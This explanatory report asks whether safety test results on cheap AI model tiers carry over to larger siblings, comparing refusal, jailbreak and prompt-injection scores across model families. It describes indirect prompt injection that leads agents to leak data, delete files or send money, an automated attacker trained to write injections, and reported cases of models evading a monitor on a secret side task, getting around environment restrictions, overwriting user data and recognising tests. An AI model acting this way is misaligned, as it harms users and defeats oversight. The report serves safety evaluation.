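# Do safety test results on small AI models predict the behaviour of larger models in the same family?

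## Model tiers and what it would mean for a safety result to transfer

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually sell several at once under one generation name, at different sizes and prices. Such a set is a model family, each member is a tier, and the other members are its siblings. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents three tiers in the GPT-5.6 family, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as the fast, affordable one. Developers and outside researchers test such models for how readily they give harmful help or obey an attacker, but the outside researchers often test only a cheap tier. Whether their results also hold for the expensive siblings depends partly on how the developer made the small model and partly on the kind of result.

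Researchers test the cheap tier to save money. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A test with 10,000 attempts, each of 2,000 tokens in and 500 out, would cost $4.50 on Haiku and $360 on Fable. Repeating the test for each of six defences would cost $27 on Haiku and $2,160 on Fable.

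Customers who send millions of requests make the same calculation, which is why small tiers exist. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises buyers to weigh task difficulty, the speed they need, cost at their volume and any limits on access. Not every user chooses a model, though. When GPT-5 users hit their usage limit in 2025, a mini version took over, according to OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks).

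Model names don't reliably show which models are closely related. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Mythos and, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable, so a difference in their test results may reflect only the safeguards. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, has GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, but only a GPT-6.1 version of Terra and a GPT-6 version of Luna. A researcher who wants a larger general-purpose model with Luna's version number has to use the older GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 4 Argon but no smaller Gemini 4 model.

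### How developers make the small tier

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The most direct way to make a small model is to put a smaller network through both stages from the start.

Distillation uses the larger model as a teacher. In ordinary pretraining the small model learns from the one token that actually came next in the text; in distillation it learns from the teacher's probability for every token that might have. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises in each context c:

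−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c), summed over the candidate tokens x

Here P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two match, so if the teacher puts 70% on one continuation and 20% on another, the student learns both probabilities, not just the most likely continuation. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so for the small models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) Google kept only a limited number of probabilities at each position. A looser form of distillation trains the small model on text generated by the larger one.

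Developers can also shrink a finished model by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantisation, which stores its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, often four bits each. Both can harm safety behaviour, though *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) cites work by Chhabra and Khalili in which quantisation usually kept refusals closer to the original model's than pruning did.

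The reason to expect a small model to behave like its larger sibling depends on how the small model was made. A quantised copy has the same learned parameters, only rounded, so it would be surprising if it behaved very differently. A distilled model can pick up its teacher's refusals only if the material it learns from contains refusals, so distillation on ordinary web text probably passes on few of them. A small model with its own pretraining run shares no parameters with its sibling, so any similarity has to come from shared data and post-training, and a smaller network may learn less well from the same training.

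Outsiders can rarely tell which route a developer took. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives one general description of training for all three tiers, without explaining how Terra and Luna were made. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the training of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in nearly identical words. All three descriptions mention "synthetic data generated by other models" without naming the models. That phrase could describe distillation from a larger Claude or many other practices.

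Google has disclosed more, stating that the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below use distillation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but not how it was derived. A small model can also be based on an earlier small model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

EU disclosure rules have revealed little about how commercial models are related. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) reviewed 80 of these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The summary form has a field for "model dependencies". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 enters "Not applicable" there, although it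 attributes some of the synthetic data to Anthropic models that are not on the market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, which leaves open whether it was distilled from one. For the GPT-5.6 family, AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* records a summary for Luna but none for Sol or Terra. Model size is usually undisclosed too. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six of thirteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. An argument that two commercial models in the same family must share a weakness because one descends from the other therefore generally rests on a guess, and showing that they share it requires testing both.

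### What the tests count

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests and try to avoid over-refusal, which is refusing legitimate ones. Both rates need to be reported together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests. Anthropic's election test, for instance, has 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all of the harmful requests and refused one of the legitimate ones (0.33%).

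A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to get a model to do what post-training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection targets the instructions the model is working under. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types new instructions into the conversation, for example to make a shop's assistant ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's private messages. The agent's user is normally the victim of such an attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

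Jailbreaks and injections are both usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), under a stated judge and a stated number of tries. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and is most often another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because researchers typically count the share of attack goals met, such as obtaining a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers may allow one attempt at each goal or several hundred.

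### Four kinds of transfer

Someone who says that a small model's results "transfer" to a larger sibling could mean any of four things:

- Rate transfer: the small model's failure rate predicts the larger sibling's.
- Ranking transfer: the order of attacks, defences or developers found on small models holds on large ones.
- Attack transfer: the particular prompts that break one model also break its sibling.
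- Defence transfer: a protective method that works on the small model also works on the larger one.

A result can transfer in one of these senses and not in another. In an invented example, three jailbreak methods succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time on a small model, and 6%, 3% and 1% of the time on its larger sibling. The ranking transfers perfectly, so a researcher who had tested only the small model could correctly tell the developer which method to deal with first, but would overestimate the large model's failure rate by a factor of ten. The figures also don't establish whether attacks transfer, because the six prompts in a hundred that break the large model with the best method may or may not be among the sixty that break the small one.

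### Repeated tries and log-odds

Attackers can try again, so many tests report success within k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 10, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so a rate that looks tolerable for one attempt can look quite bad for ten.

Real tries don't meet the formula's assumption of independence, because some prompts work more often than others. The 5% might be an average over a hundred prompts, of which five always work and ninety-five never do. Ten tries at each prompt would then still succeed on only 5% of them. Variation between prompts can only make the true figure lower than the formula's. Attackers who learn from their failures raise it, because their later attempts are better than their first.

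Chouldechova and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 100 harmful prompts on two small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), Llama 2 7B and 13B. They varied the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. One of these settings, temperature, makes the choice more random as it increases. Success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 tries rose with temperature. This happened because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a slight chance, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries. Two models in the same family could therefore have the same single-try rate but very different rates within 49 tries. This is a reason to publish results for several values of k, as Anthropic does for prompt injection with 1, 10 and 15.

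Comparisons of changes across tiers also depend on the scale used. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), make changes in low and high rates easier to compare. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. In the invented case above, the weakest method's rate falls from 10% to 1% between the small model and the large one, and the strongest method's rate falls from 60% to 6%. The second drop is six times the first in percentage points (54 against 9), equal to it as a ratio, and about a third bigger in log-odds (−3.16 against −2.40).

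The right measurement scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many attacks will get through. But changes in percentage points mostly reflect a model's starting rate, and ratios are capped, because a rate of 50% can at most double. Pal therefore used log-odds to compare the effect of jailbreak templates on twelve models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.

### When two success rates are comparable

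All of this assumes that the two rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is often false of published comparisons, and they set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. First, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable, which requires the same threat model, including the same attack goals, attacker powers and way of counting success. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A larger sample does not fix a failure of the first condition, which they liken to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

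Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison of two jailbreak methods that Huang and colleagues ran on Llama 2 13B. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request, had a success rate of 31%. The other method left the request unchanged and sampled 8 replies under each of 49 decoding settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 replies for the judge, and the success rate was 89%. But GCG had only one reply per request. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled Llama 2 7B fifty times at a high temperature on each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with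 a somewhat different judge.

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models in the same family, because attacking the small one repeatedly costs so little. A researcher who attacks the small model fifty times and the large one five times will find the large one safer even if both are equally vulnerable. The threat model also includes safeguards outside the model. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak tests without the full set of production safeguards, so its figures are not comparable with attacks on the finished product.

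Judges can distort a comparison in a subtler way, even when they are equally accurate on both models. Let α be the true success rate, and suppose the judge catches a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failed attacks as successes. The expected measured ASR is then tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected scores are 60% and 46% if t and f are 90% and 30% for one system, and 76% and 16% for the other. The values of t and f could easily differ between siblings, since a weak model may produce more muddled replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

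The choice of judge can change which of two model tiers appears more vulnerable to the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for a jailbreak on two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it succeeded 64% of the time on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

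Safety tests can also include requests that a model should answer. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten prompts on political activities, an answer to only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly within the rules. Giving the dating tips is not a safety failure, so if a small tier complies more often on such a set, part of the difference may be that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

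Differences in decoding settings are the easiest to overlook when comparing models of different sizes. Researchers tend to run small open-weight models on their own hardware, often quantised to four bits, and large ones through a company's servers with the default settings. Size, precision and decoding then change together, and Pal concedes that such a design cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models are served. Pal recommends running one model both locally and through a company's servers as a control.

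## Refusal and jailbreak scores that developers publish for each tier

Developers are best placed to compare tiers fairly, because they can run the same test on every model with the same judge and settings. In the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026, OpenAI publishes scores for Sol, Terra and Luna side by side. It runs both the refusal and jailbreak tests on the bare models, so differences in the scores should come from the models themselves.

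### Disallowed content in the GPT-5.6 family

The main refusal test uses difficult conversations from real use, in eight categories of content that OpenAI restricts. A model's score is the share of conversations in which it produced no disallowed content. In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers the same eight categories, with both models at their lowest reasoning settings (the least thinking before an answer).

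| Category | Sol, July | Terra, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
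| Gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

In July the three models scored within about 0.02 of one another in every category except gore, so a researcher who had tested only Luna could have estimated most of Sol's scores quite well. The models differ more when compared by failure rate. On extremism, Sol failed 3.8% of the conversations, twice the 1.9% that each of the other two failed. But every extremism score in the two system cards is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests that the test has 53 conversations and that Sol failed two of them and the other models one each.

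Terra beat Sol in all seven of the close categories. If the two were equally safe and each category were a coin toss, Terra would win at least seven of the eight categories about 3.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that Terra is safer on this test. Terra could also just be more cautious, which the table can't rule out because it doesn't report over-refusal.

The flagship's one apparently clear lead, on gore in July, reversed in August. The July scores are all consistent with a test of 65 conversations, of which Sol failed 19, Terra 26 and Luna 27. If Sol and Luna were equally safe, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in seven. In August, Luna outscored Sol by 0.10. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, and the versions and probably the prompts had changed, but the August comparison between the models is as fair as the July one.

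Testing only Luna would have revealed the decline in Sol's scores in July but not the declines in August. In July, all three GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5's 0.800 on gore. Luna scored 0.215 lower and Sol 0.092 lower, so Luna's result would have exaggerated Sol's decline. In August, Sol scored lower than the ChatGPT model it replaced on gore (0.765 against 0.827) and on sexual content (0.914 against 0.970), while Luna scored higher than the old model on both.

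Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, still used the July versions of Sol and Luna after the August versions reached ChatGPT. A paper that reports results for "GPT-5.6 Luna" without giving a date or product may therefore describe either version.

### Tests of skill and long conversations

The July tiers differ more clearly on a test of destructive actions. OpenAI gives each model a task in an environment that contains the user's changes and data, and checks whether the model overwrites them. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, Terra in 81% and Luna in 73%. Sol both avoided overwriting them and completed the task correctly in 44% of cases, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%.

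OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting users' changes, whereas earlier models had relied on extra cautionary prompts. Luna was still noticeably worse at this than Sol, probably because it is less competent at noticing the changes and finding a way to work around them. The combined scores fit that explanation. Among the cases where it overwrote nothing, Sol completed the task correctly 53% of the time, compared with 46% for Terra and 44% for Luna. The three tiers scored within 0.02 of one another on a test that needs less skill, which checks whether the model asks for confirmation before steps such as a financial transaction.

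More skill can also make a model less safe. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article by 鲍 on the October system card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, gives results from a test of whether models respect warnings. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol got around the restrictions in its environment 28% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 15.9%. The GPT-5.6 versions did so 34% and 27% of the time, respectively.

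Anthropic found a much larger gap between its small and large Claude models when it tested whether they could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. On one test, when the automated monitor could not read the model's reasoning, the larger Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and the smaller Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time. Anthropic gives two reasons for Haiku's low rate: the model often refused the side task, and the monitor detected most of the attempts it did make. Only the refusals are a sign of better behaviour.

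Long conversations can also reveal larger differences between models than single replies do. OpenAI ran extended conversations about self-harm with simulated users who tried to draw out bad responses, and measured the share of replies that complied with its policy. Sol scored 0.856, Terra 0.947 and Luna 0.905. The ordinary self-harm test ranked the models in the same order but understated the gap between Sol and Terra, which was 0.39 in log-odds of failure on that test and 1.10 in the extended conversations.

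Even a clear difference in such simulations may not carry over to real users. In August OpenAI found that the new Sol scored significantly lower on the self-harm simulation than the model it replaced (0.901 against 0.967). OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the disparity.

### Jailbreaks

OpenAI's jailbreak test uses attackers that probe the model, adapt and escalate over several turns. Their strategies come from OpenAI's internal red-teaming (attacks that a developer commissions on its own models). OpenAI scores responses by whether they meaningfully help someone do harm, and reports the model's worst-case robustness as the attacker's budget grows. At a high budget, both the model and the grader have to withstand every scenario, so OpenAI expects noisier scores there. It calls the results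 "directional rather than definitive".

OpenAI's written findings compare each model with its predecessors rather than with others in its family. In July it concluded that Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5 but made no similar statement about Terra or Luna. In August it judged both Sol and Luna comparable to recent predecessors. Two models can each be comparable to an older model and still differ from each other, so these findings only weakly support the idea that rates carry over from one tier to another.

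The October results show more about differences between generations than between tiers. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both withstood multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget OpenAI tested, so the new cheap model was more robust than the flagship of three months earlier. A researcher studying a current flagship may learn more from the small model of the same generation than from an old flagship, although the October comparison doesn't settle how similar the two current models are.

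Jailbreak resistance can also get worse in two tiers at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Astra is the release's frontier model and Sol its efficient one. If both had regressed before the adjustment, testing Sol would have given OpenAI a useful warning about Astra.

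### Refusals across Claude tiers

Anthropic reports two refusal tests for models that act as agents. In the first, Claude works as a coding agent and receives 61 cyber-related requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests to write malware. Each request is repeated ten times. In the second, Claude controls a computer and receives 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The table shows the share refused. Mythos 5.1 belongs to the tier above Opus, and Haiku 4.5 is the previous small model.

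| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Harmful computer tasks | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

On both tests, Mythos refused most often, but Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than the larger Opus 5.5. The gaps between Haiku and Opus are small for tests of this length. The 3.3 percentage points on the coding test amount to two requests out of 61, and the 3.1 points on the computer tasks to three or four out of 112. The change from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is much larger, at 18 and 24 points.

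Anthropic also gave Haiku 5.5 a set of 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. The model helped with 98.9% of them, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so its refusal score does not come from refusing everything to do with security. By contrast, Anthropic states in the Sonnet 5 system card that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

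In longer conversations about elections, no recent model that Anthropic tested did better than the smallest, Haiku 5.5. Another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break its election rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of conversations when accessed directly by developers and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5.

The previous small model, Haiku 4.5, also did well on a broader measure. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model showed a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 in an automated alignment assessment. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a small model's failure rate is an upper bound for larger models in its family. Larger Claude models do perform better on prompt-injection tests, but plain refusals don't follow the same pattern.

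### What similar scores can establish

The most likely reason that models in the same family refuse plain harmful requests at similar rates is that developers give them similar post-training. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna both carried over safety improvements from GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI updated the safety training data for both. Many harmful requests are easy to recognise, so a small model can presumably learn to refuse them about as well as a large one. That would also explain why smaller models are worse at avoiding destructive actions, which takes more skill.

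But similar scores may also mean that a test is too easy. A model that failed 0.5% of the time would have a 22% chance of matching Haiku 5.5's perfect score on Anthropic's 300 harmful election requests (0.995^300, if the requests are independent), and one that failed 1% of the time would have a 5% chance. Two models in the same family could both score 100% even if one failed ten times as often as the other. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary published on LessWrong, describes Anthropic's general test of harmful requests as saturated, with Opus 4.5 at 99.78%. It treats the rate of over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests) as more informative: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for the older Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The gap between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a larger model can over-refuse more often than a smaller one, but both rates are so low that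 few users would notice.

OpenAI responded to saturation by building a harder test from conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally. This leaves room for scores to differ, but it biases the test against models that make the same mistakes as those earlier models. If Sol resembles them more closely than Terra does, the bias could account for some of Terra's small lead. OpenAI points out that this selection also makes the failure rates much higher than in ordinary use.

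The developer's policy also determines what counts as a failure. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz objects to scoring mental-health conversations by policy violations, because a model may sometimes have to break the policy to help a person in danger. GPT-5.5 scored 0.820 on the simulated mental-health conversations, against 0.991 for Sol, yet Mowshowitz recalled no complaints about how GPT-5.5 handled such questions. On this view, a tier's higher score may mean only that it follows OpenAI's rules more strictly.

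Developers also choose which results to highlight for each tier. In its public summaries, Anthropic features election integrity and agentic safety for Haiku 5.5, political even-handedness and honesty for Sonnet 5.5, and disordered eating and escapes from a restricted computer environment for Opus 5.5. The full system cards contain more, but readers of the summaries can compare the three models only where Anthropic mentions another model's score. Comparing models from different developers is even harder. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and would like each company to test the other's models.

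### Safeguards that differ by tier

Models tested without product safeguards can score differently from the products themselves. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, but it does not list them for Luna. Suppose that Sol and Luna both complied with 10% of a set of jailbreaks, and that classifiers stopped nine in ten of Sol's harmful answers and none of Luna's. An outsider who attacked the products would measure 1% for Sol and 10% for Luna, and might conclude that the larger model had learned to refuse better.

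OpenAI also lets users retry blocked requests on less capable models. This is convenient for someone with a legitimate question, but a tester who retries this way is then testing a different model.

Anthropic's biology safeguards also differ by tier. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the filters it had used for Opus 5, which are meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict research capabilities with both harmful and beneficial uses. These filters might therefore block a biologist's legitimate question that Haiku 5.5 would answer, even if the underlying models would respond identically. A generation earlier, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a less restrictive safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

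Instructions added by the product can also affect scores. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But in the election conversations, Haiku 4.5 scored 87% on claude.ai and 93% without those instructions. The two results come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that the same system prompt helps every tier equally.

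Strong outer safeguards can also hide a problem in the underlying model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer classifiers off rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biological screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone who could test only the product would have missed both the problem and the fix.

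The same episode limits how much can be inferred from model size. SecureBio reports that the variants it tested shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, and changing those safeguards took refusals on this task from rare to universal within weeks. That change is far larger than any difference between the siblings in OpenAI's refusal table. On a narrow topic, a small model's refusal rate may therefore reflect the safeguards the developer had applied by the test date more than it reflects the family.

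### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. Anthropic withheld some results for Haiku 4.5 for this reason, according to a passage of the model's system card, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. The results came from staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it appeared to be in a test, as Sonnet 4.5 had. Because the scenarios were all variants of three basic stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised many of them without mentioning it, and did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

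Test awareness may not affect all models in a family equally, which makes their scores harder to compare. 鲍 reports OpenAI's observation that models get better at recognising tests as they become more intelligent, which suggests that the larger model will usually be more aware. If awareness improves its behaviour, its scores will look too good beside the smaller model's. The effect can also go the other way, since OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt-injection attack. Small models can be test-aware too, as Haiku 4.5 is, so choosing a cheap tier doesn't avoid the problem.

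Plain refusal tests are probably less affected by a model recognising that it is being tested, because it should refuse a request for malware either way. Staged scenarios are more vulnerable, as are long simulated conversations if the simulated user is unconvincing.

Developers can reduce the problem by using real conversations instead of tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated judge then labelled the replies. OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and the estimated rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method predicted that Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, whereas Sol had failed 5.2% of the conversations in the hard test. Comparing such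 estimates for Sol, Terra and Luna would show better than any of the published tables whether rates in ordinary use carry over from one tier to another, but OpenAI ran the simulation only for Sol.

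## Prompt-injection benchmarks run on several tiers

Two tests of indirect prompt injection rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. Anthropic ran the first test, using a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds tests of AI security, and published the results in July 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The test measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 tries. Sol, the flagship, did best and Luna, the cheapest model, did worst. In August, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker called GPT-Red to its GPT-5.6 system card. Luna did best and Sol worst against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, according to the rates in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

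OpenAI also has two older tests that use known attacks. One hides instructions in material from connectors, which link the model to services such as email. The other puts stronger attacks in search results and in the output of other software the model calls. The table gives failure rates for all four tests.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
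| GPT-Red, average per query | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The connector test is too easy to show differences between the tiers, and the other three tests each rank them in a different order. A researcher who had only Luna's results would have overestimated Sol's failure rate by more than a factor of two on the Gray Swan benchmark, overestimated it slightly on the search test, and underestimated it somewhat against GPT-Red.

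Failure rates on the search test differ much less between tiers than between generations. GPT-5.1 failed 57.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 30.3%, both far more often than Luna. OpenAI dropped both older tests in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described them as saturated by recent models.

### How the two tests work

The Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote during a red-teaming competition. It has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. A hidden instruction tells the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Anthropic reports removing duplicates and selecting 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the models in the competition. Every model is tested on the same attacks. Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards, and tested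 other developers' models through their public APIs, which may include safeguards.

GPT-Red writes new attacks for each model it faces. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by having it play against a varied group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and one place to put its text, such as a search result. It can try drafts on the defender, see the results and revise them before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if that attack is valid and works, while the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

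The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, was much stronger than the people who had entered an earlier Gray Swan competition. In OpenAI's replica of that competition, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models in similar scenarios and let GPT-Red control a single message. GPT-Red made about one successful attack per 27 queries to Sol and one per 34 to Luna.

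### What could reverse the order

The differences between the two designs are documented, but how they affect the order of the tiers is mostly conjecture. The published figures do rule out some of the simpler explanations.

The order may depend on the number of attempts. A single Gray Swan attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15), but Anthropic measured 20.0%. Sol's failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the cases. For example, if attempts succeeded one time in seven on 22% of the cases and never on the rest, the success rates would be roughly the 3.1% and 20.0% observed.

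Terra's and Luna's failures could be spread more evenly across cases than Sol's, which would raise their fifteen-try rates without raising their single-try rates. But even if Luna's failures were spread perfectly evenly, it would need a single-try rate of 3.8% to reach 43.9% in fifteen independent tries, which is above Sol's 3.1%. The equivalent minimum for Terra is 2.4%. The number of tries could therefore explain why Sol and Terra change places, but probably not why Luna goes from last to first. (If no case had more than one successful try, Luna's minimum would be 43.9/15, or 2.9%, about level with Sol.) Luna's true single-try rate is probably well above these minimums. It would be near 7% if its failures were as concentrated as those of Sol, whose fifteen-try rate is about 6.5 times its single-try rate.

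The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is a more promising explanation. A fixed set tests for weaknesses that attackers have already found in other models, whereas GPT-Red searches for weaknesses in the specific model it is attacking. In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to that defender. Luna might have more of the common weaknesses and Sol slightly more of its own, which would fit both results, but this is a guess. It could be tested by running the GPT-Red attacks found for each model on the other.

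Fixed sets also vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the set from the 2025 competition, after a human check corrected one grading error. OpenAI also kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, whole datasets and one whole domain out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these held-out attacks. So a fixed set can be much easier or much harder than a live attack by GPT-Red, depending on who chose the attacks and how.

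Anthropic's choice of attacks that transfer well is one such decision. It makes the benchmark harder for models that were not in the competition, because the attacks have already worked on several others. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because competitors had attacked that model. It is less clear why the selection would hurt Luna more than Sol. Perhaps attacks that work on many models exploit a basic confusion about whose instructions to follow, and larger models are better at avoiding it.

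Training could also have affected the order, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it. This training may not help much against other attackers. OpenAI reports that each new model has resisted GPT-Red better than the last, yet on the Gray Swan benchmark Sol's 20.0% is almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The perfect score on the 2025 human attacks is some evidence that the training generalised, at least to older attacks of a similar kind.

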